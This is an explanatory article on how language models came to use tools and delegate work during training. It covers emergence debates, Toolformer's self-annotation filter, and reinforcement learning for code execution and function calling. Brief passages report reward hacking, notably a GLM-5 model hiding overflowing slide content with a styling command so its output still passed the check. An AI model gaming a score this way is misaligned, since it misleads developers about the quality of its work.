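# How language models came to use tools, delegate to subagents and pass theory-of-mind tests during training

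## What it means for a capability to appear during training

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and research agents all rely on this operation. Current models also call outside programs for work they do badly themselves, hand parts of a task to other copies of themselves, and answer questions about what other people believe. These capabilities have different origins. Developers may have trained the model for a capability directly, or it may be a by-product of training for something else. A program around the model may also elicit it without any change to the model.

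### A calculator, a research task and a moved object

Suppose a user asks for 48,317 times 2,906. A model that answers from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, has to get all nine digits right. A model with a calculator can instead make a tool call, which means it writes text in an agreed format, such as `calculator("48317 * 2906")`, and stops. A program outside the model reads that text, does the multiplication and adds 140,409,202 to the model's input. The model then continues writing, using the result. Nathan Lambert, in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture on how developers train such models, stresses that the model only ever emits tokens. The surrounding program, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, lists the available tools at the start of the input, runs the calls, trims the history when it grows too long and limits what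 the model can access.

A longer job might be to find the year in which each of thirty European cities opened its first metro line. A single run of the model would have to read dozens of web pages, which would all take up room in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A scaffold can instead let the first run, the orchestrator, split the list into six groups of five cities and start six subagents, each a separate run with its own context window. Each subagent searches, reads and sends back five dates, so the orchestrator gets all thirty without the web pages taking up its context window. The orchestrator can start a subagent with an ordinary tool call. Some scaffolds also let subagents start their own subagents, and recursion depth is the number of levels of delegation below the first run.

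The third capability is passing tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Psychologists devised false-belief tasks to measure this ability in young children. For example, Maya puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and while she is away, Tom moves them to a coat pocket. Where will Maya look for them when she comes back? The right answer is the drawer, because she did not see Tom move them. A language model needs no outside program for this test, and it passes if it gives "drawer" a higher probability than "pocket" as the next word.

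### The stages of training and the signal in each

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model reads a passage and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token; training then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the model maximises the sum, over all positions t in the text, of

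log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.11 to this sum of log probabilities, and a token that it gave 0.5 contributes about −0.69. The pretraining loss, the usual measure of how far training has come, is the average of these contributions with the sign flipped. Training corrects the model on every token, but nobody marks which tokens matter for which capability. Web text contains arithmetic, code that calls functions, and stories about people who are mistaken, and training tends to reinforce whatever helps the model predict such text.

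*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The developers then trained the models on 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction following, and on another 50 or 100 billion to extend the context window. Developers call continued training on selected data midtraining. It keeps the pretraining objective and changes only the data.

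Midtraining matters to the question of origins because developers have begun to include tool use in it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes open models midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens. During this stage, the developers extended the context window from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens and added agentic data (material on carrying out tasks over many steps) as soon as the extension began. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a midtraining recipe built on agent traces, which are records of a model's actions alternating with its tools' responses. People in the field still call a model that has been midtrained but has not gone through the later stages a base model, but that label is no longer fair evidence, as it was in 2023, that the model has seen little tool use except by accident.

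Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect worked examples, each an instruction with a good response, and train the model to imitate them by making the response more probable given the instruction. For tool use, an example is a whole transcript with the question, the call, the result and the final answer. Lambert notes that trainers leave the tool's result out of the loss, since the model has to write the call and use the result, not predict it. In midtraining, some groups include tool responses so that the model also learns how its environment reacts, though this risks using capacity on file dumps and error logs.

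In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of imitating examples. Each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A complete attempt, with all its steps and tool calls, is called a rollout. One widely used family of methods, named after GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares rollouts within a group, and a single training step is simple enough to work through by hand.

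For example, a model might attempt one arithmetic problem eight times, with a checker giving 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Each attempt is weighted by its score minus that average, which is +0.75 for the two correct attempts and −0.25 for the six wrong ones. The update uses these weights to raise the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lower the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones. Common versions also divide the weights by the spread of the scores, which changes their size but not their sign. The model then moves on to the next problem.

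Suppose that both correct attempts called the calculator and only one wrong attempt did. The weights on calculator calls add up to 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25, so calls become more likely, even though the checker scored only the final answer. Whether this counts as training for tool use depends partly on how the term is defined. The developers supplied the tool and a score that the tool helps to raise, and comparing the attempts produced the habit of calling it.

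If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from that step. This kind of RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. The signal is also sparse. Lambert estimates that a long agentic rollout contains 100,000 to a million tokens, with one score for the whole rollout. RL also reinforces any behavior that raises the score, even if it doesn't improve the work, a problem called reward hacking. When the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, used RL to improve its slide design, the model found a styling command that hid overflowing content, so that a slide with too much on it still measured the correct shape.

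### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes two senses of "emergent". In the older sense, almost everything a neural network can do is emergent, because people design only the network's simple structure and the training procedure. In the newer sense, the word covers only abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

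The newer sense comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They conclude that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance, which stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then climbs. Their best-known example is arithmetic with a few worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, three model families did no better than guessing at around 10 billion parameters, but clearly better at 70 to 280 billion.

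Wei and colleagues thought these sizes could vary between model families. On 14 tasks where models with 137 and 175 billion parameters were still near chance, a 62-billion-parameter model from a later family, PaLM, did better than chance. They suggested better data and design choices as possible reasons. So the 13-billion-parameter threshold for arithmetic depends on the model family and its training mix as much as on arithmetic itself.

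Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and a test gives credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, the share of exact answers is p^L. (They concede that the errors are not really independent, and use this as an approximation.) For a ten-token answer:

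| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily as the model improves, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on a hundred questions about nine times out of ten.

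Schaeffer and colleagues then checked this against real models. They rescored GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. The sudden jump in performance became a gradual improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

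This is a strong argument against inferring a sudden change inside the model from a sudden change in its score. But Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not rule out emergent abilities in large models, and an all-or-nothing score sometimes measures what matters in practice. A scaffold cannot run a tool call that is nine-tenths correct, and a user who gets a wrong product is helped little by eight of its nine digits being right. If a model goes from 0.1% to 35% valid calls, it has in practice gone from being unable to use tools to being able to use them some of the time, even if the underlying probabilities changed smoothly. That smoothness does help anyone trying to forecast the change.

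Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The jumps disappeared, though later work found cases where the jumps remain.

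In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested saved checkpoints. On MMLU, a similar Chinese examination, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the examinations by the probability of the correct choice, a continuous measure. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but in their view this need not reflect progress on the task. Checkpoints with equal loss performed alike regardless of model size, which suggests that size was a proxy for how far training had progressed.

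In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in random factors such as their starting weights. On additions longer than any in training, models of the same size tended to split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. The same happened when they reset part of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model 80 times and retrained it on a mix with 10% multiple-choice questions. One cluster scored near 0% because it never produced an answer in the right format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The split remained under continuous measures. On this account, each run either gets the skill or misses it, and the probability of getting it rises gradually with model size. Nearly everyone trains only one model per size, so the size at which they see a jump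 depends partly on luck.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, observed the same thing within single training runs. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, ten times each, and searched the saved checkpoints to find when each model could first continue a repeated string. The ability appeared at different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models, and some of the smaller models never gained it. It appeared abruptly, at the same time as a change in the model's attention patterns, which govern which earlier tokens feed into a prediction. Copying the new patterns for 16 of the network's attention heads into the checkpoint just before the jump recovered most of the gain. This is very direct evidence of a real internal change, though copying a string is far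 simpler than delegating research.

Conversely, small networks trained on modular arithmetic can stay near chance on new problems for a long time and then improve suddenly, even though the internal circuit that does the calculation has been developing the whole time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, argues that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody yet has a general way to tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in mechanism.

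### Four questions to ask of each case

A model can have been trained for a behaviour even if no test question leaked into its training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. With equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on school mathematics. Both gaps shrank to about half a point after every model received the same fine-tuning on questions of the relevant type. The newer models' advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from more practice at that kind of question. As this practice increased, the apparent threshold in model size also faded, even on MMLU, where changing the scoring method does not remove it.

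Was the behaviour present before that training? A low score beforehand can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the test failed to bring it out, and the scaffold alone can make the difference. Lambert cites an experiment by the chip maker NVIDIA in which one model started at 3.8% on a set of real software repairs inside one scaffold and at 34.6% inside another. RL added 22.6 points in the first and 0.6 in the second. With only the first pair of numbers, one would conclude that RL had taught the model to repair software. What it mostly taught, on Lambert's reading, was an unfamiliar scaffold. (Whether RL ever creates an ability, or only elicits what is there, is a dispute of its own.)

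The scale or stage at which a capability appears depends as much on the form of the test as on the model. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested factual knowledge throughout training in several formats. The model could complete a sentence with the facts at around 70,000 training steps, answer open questions at 85,000 and answer multiple-choice questions at 99,000. It could not answer multiple-choice questions containing a negation until 868,000 steps, and it could judge whether a statement was true only in a later stage of pretraining. A claim about when a capability appeared is somewhat doubtful if it rests on only one format or one training run.

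*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, holds that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up under changes to the score, the prompt and the subset of questions, and under an examination of the mechanism. For tool use, a fair altered test would give the model a tool it has never seen, or a problem that the calculator doesn't help with. For delegation, it would use a task that doesn't split neatly. For the story about the keys, it is enough to let Maya watch through the window while Tom moves them. The right answer is then the coat pocket, but a model that has only matched the familiar plot will still answer "drawer".

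## Toolformer, a model that learned tool calls from its own annotated text

By late 2022 there were two main ways to get a language model to use a tool, and both relied on people showing the model how to do the task. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with a text-only web browser, because a pretrained model would not have learned the format of the browser's commands. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, mostly left the model's weights unchanged and instead put up to six hand-written examples in the prompt of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Each example alternated written reasoning with Wikipedia searches, and the model continued in the same pattern. *ReAct* thus mainly elicited abilities the model already had, and the method may be fragile. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting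 for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed its success in a text-based game to how closely the examples resembled the test problems.

In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, wanted a model that could call tools in any text without needing examples for each task or thousands of recorded human demonstrations. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and had it write its own training examples. They gave it five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system.

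### From web text to training examples

To have GPT-J propose calls, Schick and colleagues first wrote a prompt for each tool, with an instruction and a few sentences in which they had inserted calls by hand. In one sentence, about living in Paris from 1994 to 2011, the call `Calculator(2011 - 1994)` comes just before "17 years". Given the prompt and a passage of ordinary web text, GPT-J assigned each position in the passage a probability that a call should start there. By default, the program kept up to five positions with a probability of at least 5% and had GPT-J write up to five calls at each. It then ran all the calls and stored the results.

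Many of these calls were useless, and nobody marked which. Schick and colleagues let the original text decide: a call was worth keeping if its result made the next few words easier to predict. For a call at position i in a passage x_1, …, x_n, they defined the loss

L(z) = −Σ w_{j−i} · log P(x_j | z, x_1, …, x_{j−1}), summed over j from i to n.

Here z is any text that the program puts in front of the passage. The weights w are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens after the call and zero after that, so a result has to help almost immediately. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with z empty and one with z containing the call but no result. The program keeps the call if

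L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

The threshold τ was 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which produced few usable examples. Including the call without its result in L⁻ matters because the wording of a call can itself help predict the next words. Such a call would otherwise meet the threshold regardless of what the tool returned.

Finally, the program inserted the surviving calls and their results into the passages. Schick and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on up to 25,000 of these passages per tool, still training it to predict the next token. When the fine-tuned model writes a tool call, it ends the call with an arrow, and the scaffold then runs the tool.

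### One sentence through the filter

In the sentence "The museum sold 240 tickets on Saturday and 385 on Sunday, 625 in all," GPT-J might propose `Calculator(240 + 385)` just before "625", and the calculator would return 625. The losses below are invented, and each word, number or full stop counts as one token.

| Token after the call | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
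| 625 | 1/3 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| in | 4/15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| all | 1/5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| full stop | 2/15 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| first word of the next sentence | 1/15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Weighted loss** | | **2.6** | **2.4** | **0.8** |

L⁻ is the smaller of 2.6 and 2.4, and L⁺ is 0.8. The difference is 1.6, well above the calculator's threshold of 0.5, so the program keeps the call. Nearly all of the gain comes from the token "625", whose loss falls from 6.0 to 0.6 as its probability rises from about 0.2% to about 55%. If GPT-J had generated `Calculator(385 - 240)` instead, the result, 145, would not have helped to predict "625". The difference would have been about zero, and the program would have dropped the call.

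In practice, the scores did not always match how useful a call was. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the text gave the length, scored 2.08. A calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33, although Schick and colleagues judged it useful. A search for "Fast train success" returned the chart history of a rock single and still scored 0.92, just below the usual threshold. Schick and colleagues thought a little noise of this kind might help, since it discourages the model from blindly following what a tool returns.

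### Results against a model 25 times larger

Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with the original GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions. The prompts contained no worked examples for any of the models. The first three tests in the table use arithmetic word problems, and the other three use factual questions.

| Test (% correct) | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls switched off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
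|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Web Questions | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

On arithmetic, Toolformer called the calculator for 97.9% of the problems and got at least twice as many right as GPT-3. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the same web text without the calls made little difference, with scores of 9.6, 5.0 and 9.3 on the three benchmarks. With calls switched off, Toolformer still did somewhat better than GPT-J, perhaps because it had been trained on many sums and their results. On factual questions, where it relied on Wikipedia search, it beat GPT-J but not GPT-3. Schick and colleagues attributed this to a crude search engine and the model's inability to rephrase a query that had returned nothing useful.

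Toolformer also beat GPT-3 at completing short factual statements, by 53.5% to 39.8% on the largest gap of three sets. That result is harder to credit to the 6.7-billion-parameter model, because it passed 98.1% of these statements to the question-answering system, which is itself a language model with access to documents. (For the factual questions in the table, Schick and colleagues switched that system off, since its developers had trained it on Natural Questions.)

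*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as GPT-J's pretraining, and that GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much computation as Toolformer's. On arithmetic, adding tools therefore helped more than a twentyfold increase in training computation. But the benefit depends heavily on how badly the model does without tools, and GPT-J was very bad at arithmetic. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) compares newer models with and without tools and finds the largest average gain on short factual questions, while the gains on mathematics are weak or negative.

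### The threshold at 775 million parameters

Schick and colleagues also tested whether smaller models could learn to use tools. They applied the method to four GPT-2 models, with 124 million, 355 million, 775 million and 1.6 billion parameters, using only the calculator, Wikipedia search and the question-answering system. Tools generally made little difference to the two smallest models and clearly helped only from around 775 million parameters. The exception was Wikipedia search, which helped smaller models too, and the researchers attributed this to its ease of use. Larger models were better both at answering unaided and at using the tools, so the gap between their results with and without tools was still wide at 6.7 billion parameters.

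This threshold fits emergence as Wei and colleagues define it, and the doubts about sudden jumps apply to it too. The paper tested so few model sizes that the change could lie anywhere between 355 and 775 million parameters. The method is also hard for a small model, which has to learn from examples scattered through web text when to call a tool, how to phrase the call and how to use the answer.

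With more direct training, much smaller models can call tools. In December 2025, Google released *FunctionGemma*, a 270-million-parameter model designed specifically to turn requests into function calls, as Ji notes in *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (2026). Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 58% to 85% on a set of phone commands, such as adding a contact or switching on the flashlight. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) recommends 350 million parameters for this kind of work, but warns that its model may not cope with other tool formats or ambiguous requests. Neither case repeats Schick and colleagues' experiment, since the developers trained for a narrow format instead of filtering web text, but both show that the 775 million figure is specific to one training recipe and one family of models.

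*ReAct* has a similar result at a larger scale. When Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, the mix of reasoning and searching did worst of four prompting styles. After they fine-tuned the same models on 3,000 successful transcripts, the mix did best, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompted version of the 62-billion-parameter one.

### How far the model taught itself

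*Toolformer*, subtitled "Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Use Tools", used 18 hand-written examples in its prompts: five each for the calculator and the calendar, three each for search and translation, and two for question answering. Lambert's summary that the method needs no human demonstrations of tool use therefore isn't quite right, and Schick and colleagues themselves mention a handful of demonstrations per tool. The examples were far fewer than WebGPT's 6,000, but they showed GPT-J the format of a call, what to put in it and where in a sentence it belongs.

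People also made most of the choices around the model. They picked tools to address known weaknesses of language models and wrote rules for finding text where a tool call might help. One rule for the calculator selected text with three numbers close together, one of them the result of an operation on the other two. Even so, more than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

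GPT-J could propose tool calls before fine-tuning only because pretraining had taught it to continue a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning made it write calls without those examples. The filter also depended on human writing. A calculator call passed because someone had already done the sum and written the answer in the web text for some other purpose.

GPT-J placed and phrased the calls, and its prediction losses determined which ones were kept. It also partly learned when a tool was needed. With ordinary decoding (always taking the likeliest next token), Toolformer called a tool for 40.3% of one set of factual statements. It got 44.3% of the rest right, compared with 34.9% of all statements when tools were switched off, so it tended to call tools for the statements it would otherwise have got wrong. On Web Questions, it called a tool for only 8.5% of questions and gained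 almost nothing. For the main results, Schick and colleagues therefore had the model start a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten likeliest next tokens. This raised calls on Web Questions to 100% and the score from 19.3% to 26.3%, but the model was no longer selective about when to call a tool. The decision to call a tool in the main results thus came largely from a setting that people chose.

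Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, removed the examples. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, already trained to follow instructions, a description of three tools and the format for calling them. The model could call the tools from the description alone. They then had it attempt questions with known answers and fine-tuned it on its own correct attempts. When they kept only the attempts that used a tool, the model's rate of calling tools on school mathematics rose from 7% to 75%, but its accuracy fell from 64% to 49%. Training on correct attempts both with and without tools worked better. This version scored 35.3% on questions about obscure subjects, compared with 31.6% for the original model without tools, but it still did slightly worse than the original without tools on school mathematics.

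A model that already follows instructions can evidently do without Schick and colleagues' examples of the format. Knowing when a call will help is harder to learn. Keeping every tool call that ended in a correct answer includes many that the model didn't need, a problem that *Toolformer*'s comparison with the uncalled text was designed to avoid. But a comparison of this kind is no guarantee. Luo and colleagues also trained a version on questions that the model got right with a tool and wrong without one, and it did worse on all four test sets than the version trained on mixed attempts. (*Tool-R0* (2026) drops even the question sets and has one agent invent tasks for another, with rewards for both.)

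Toolformer is therefore a case of direct training. Its developers wanted the model to make tool calls, so they built a dataset of them and fine-tuned the model on it. Their method was new in that people had to write little of the dataset.

### From single calls to a standard feature

GPT-J proposed each call independently, so the training text had no examples of one call using the result of another, and Toolformer could not chain tools. In tests, Schick and colleagues also allowed at most one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools in an endless loop. Toolformer therefore could not answer a question about a footballer's current team in the best way, which would be to get the date from the calendar and then ask about that date. It also could not browse through search results or refine a query. Whether it made a call often depended on the exact wording of the input, and did not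 depend on how much computation the call required.

Toolformer also learned its five tools by name, so adding a sixth would have meant generating and filtering more text. In June 2023, OpenAI added function calling to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which instead let developers describe the available functions in each request. The model can respond with a function call, which the developer's own code then runs. The programmer Simon Willison described this as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. The model therefore has to handle tools it was not trained on, and Lambert treats this as a skill that model developers train like any other.

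The training data for tool use has also grown. For *K2-Horizon*, the developers crawled a public registry of tool servers, kept those whose tools returned real data, and used the resulting transcripts in midtraining. Other groups still start from ordinary text, as Schick and colleagues did. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) converts text into multi-turn tool-use transcripts without a fixed list of tools.

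Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MidTool*, measured how much such data adds. They built a midtraining set of 20.3 billion tokens from web pages, manuals, code and tool descriptions, and had larger models write tool-use examples based on them. In *Toolformer*, by contrast, the model in training wrote its own. They then gave a 4-billion-parameter base model the same fine-tuning after different kinds of midtraining, and tested it on a standard function-calling benchmark:

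| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.7% |
| Midtraining on the source texts alone, then fine-tuning | 42.3% |
| Midtraining on the texts and the written examples, then fine-tuning | 50.3% |
| The same, followed by RL | 54.2% |

Reading about tools helped a little, but worked examples helped much more. Without midtraining, adding RL left the overall score at 39.5%, no better than fine-tuning alone. Midtraining on the full set also raised the score after fine-tuning from 15.5% to 26.6% on tasks that require several calls in sequence. But every version scored zero on web search in a separate benchmark that uses real tool servers. Jiang and colleagues concluded that gathering evidence and revising the search over many steps probably needs its own training data.

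## Reinforcement learning that taught models when to run code and call tools

Toolformer learned from tool calls that had passed a filter, so its developers had to decide in advance what made a call useful. Reinforcement learning can avoid that decision, because rewarding only the final answer favours tool calls wherever they help. In 2025, several groups tried this with code execution, mostly on competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers and language models often make mistakes in long calculations.

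### Code execution from a reward for correct answers

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes the simplest version of the experiment. Researchers at Fudan University, the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and East China Normal University started from Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters and did no fine-tuning on tool-use examples. The model made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem. Whenever it wrote a block of Python code, the scaffold ran the code and returned the output. The reward depended on the final answer, not on whether the model wrote code. The researchers excluded problems on which more than 80% or fewer than 20% of the attempts succeeded, because the model learns little when nearly all its attempts get the same score.

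The share of responses containing code fell at first, then rose sharply along with the share of correct answers that involved code. The trained 7-billion-parameter model used code in 89% of its responses on three standard tests. The number of calls per response stayed low, usually between one and two, and over 90% of the correct responses with code ran it only once. The researchers suggest that early attempts with several calls earned poor rewards because the code was bad, which pushed the model towards writing a single good program.

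The table shows average scores on seven sets of problems, six of them from difficult competitions.

| Parameters | RL without code | RL with code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.6% | 17.2% |
| 7 billion | 18.9% | 31.0% |
| 32 billion | 35.9% | 34.2% to 39.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter row is the fairest comparison with an outside model, because both models learned from the same problems with the same RL algorithm. The gain came from the harder competitions. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition, code raised the score from 16.7% to 50.0%, or from 5 of the 30 problems to 15. On the easier MATH-500 set, the model with code scored slightly lower, at 80.2% against 82.2%. At 32 billion parameters, where the training data and algorithm also differed, the advantage nearly vanished. The "scaling law" of the title is a set of upward trends, and the researchers left its mathematical form to future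 work.

The experiment also shows that access to the tool during training mattered. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model without code execution, then allowed it four calls per problem in the test. It wrote very little code and averaged 22.7%. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 used no code when offered the tool. The math version of Qwen2.5, whose developers had trained it to combine reasoning with code, used the tool in 95% of responses.

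The base model was already writing some code before RL, since the share of answers containing code fell at the start of training and so must have begun above zero. The model had seen plenty of Python in pretraining, and the scaffold detected the ordinary marker that opens a Python block in web documents, so the model had no new format to learn. RL made code more common in its answers and, because the code now ran, more useful.

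In a parallel experiment, *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) started from the mathematical version of the Qwen2.5 base model and reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, 14 points above RL without tools. The Fudan group started from the general model, so earlier mathematical training is somewhat less likely to explain its result.

### ReTool and its worked examples

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) gave their model much more help before RL. They started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already trained to follow instructions. They had a language model rewrite existing worked solutions to mathematics problems, replacing the hand calculations with code and its output. They then discarded solutions with a wrong format or final answer and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on the rest for two epochs (full passes through the data).

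Feng and colleagues also told the model in the RL prompt that it could write Python, that a sandbox would run the code and that the output might help its reasoning. The reward was +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. They gave no separate reward for code that ran without errors, to reduce reward hacking. When code failed, the scaffold returned the error message to the model.

| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
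|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | not reported |
| SFT on solutions with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Text-only SFT and RL, over 1,000 steps | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| SFT with code, then RL with code, 400 steps | 67.0% | 49.3% |

These scores are averages over 32 runs of each exam, so they vary less than scores from a single run. SFT with code added 14 points on the 2024 exam, and RL added another 26. The text-only model also had SFT before its RL, so it is a reasonable baseline for measuring the tool's effect.

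During RL, the share of responses containing code rose to almost 98%. The programs became nearly five times as long, and the model began writing them earlier in its responses. Responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 because a few lines of code replaced pages of arithmetic. Feng and colleagues also describe an "aha moment", in which the model called a function it had not defined, read the error message and wrote a corrected program. They call this emergent because no training example showed code being corrected. But their instructions for rewriting the worked solutions were to keep unsuccessful attempts in the reasoning, so the model had probably seen many examples of noticing a mistake and starting again, which would make it easier to learn to respond to error messages in the same way.

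*OpenForgeRL* (2026), a later study of agents that use many tools, gives a more modest picture of error recovery. It compares 100 transcripts from a model after SFT with 100 from the same model after further RL. In one scaffold, general shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all calls as the model turned to more specialized tools. In another, RL improved recovery from failed commands, but recovery remained the weakest ability measured, and the researchers suspect that it needs its own training data.

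Training a model to run code earlier and more often does not necessarily make its answers better. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) noticed that an RL-trained model with 8 billion parameters mostly reasoned in text and ran code near the end. They first added a small reward for early code, but training became unstable and the reward collapsed. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, their scores differ only by the bonus, and dividing by the spread of the scores magnifies this small difference. About half of the correct attempts then get a negative weight because their code came later than average. When Lin and Xu instead applied a limited bonus after calculating the weights, the first call moved from around token 4,000 to token 1,000 and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed the same.

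### Rewards for the call itself

Checking only the final answer works for mathematics, but many tools don't lead to an answer that a program can check. Booking a table for four, for example, requires calling the right function with the right restaurant, time and number of people. Several groups therefore reward the call directly, by comparing it with a reference call. In the mathematics experiments, tool use was instead a by-product of training for correct answers.

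In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argued that matching final answers is too coarse a signal when a task involves several tools with different parameters. Their reward scores the format, the choice of tool and the arguments separately. They used it to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These generally did better than the same models after supervised fine-tuning, though the gains varied between models and tests.

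Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, found by contrast that partial credit lowered performance. Their reward is 1 if the model writes its reasoning in the required format and the call matches the reference exactly, apart from argument order, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.8% on a standard function-calling benchmark, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 84.0%. Giving 0.2 for the correct format lowered the model's score to 83.7%, and giving another 0.2 for the correct function name lowered it to 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, since a model can earn partial credit for calls that would fail.

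The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues split longer conversations into single steps and checked the call at every step, so their all-or-nothing reward gives much more detailed feedback than one score for a whole task. The differences between their reward schemes are also only one or two points.

The format requirement had a larger effect. Without it, the model trained with the exact-match reward scored 81.9%, almost three points lower. RL here improved the calls partly by training the model to reason before making them, in a structure the developers had prescribed. The method helped models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters much less than larger ones.

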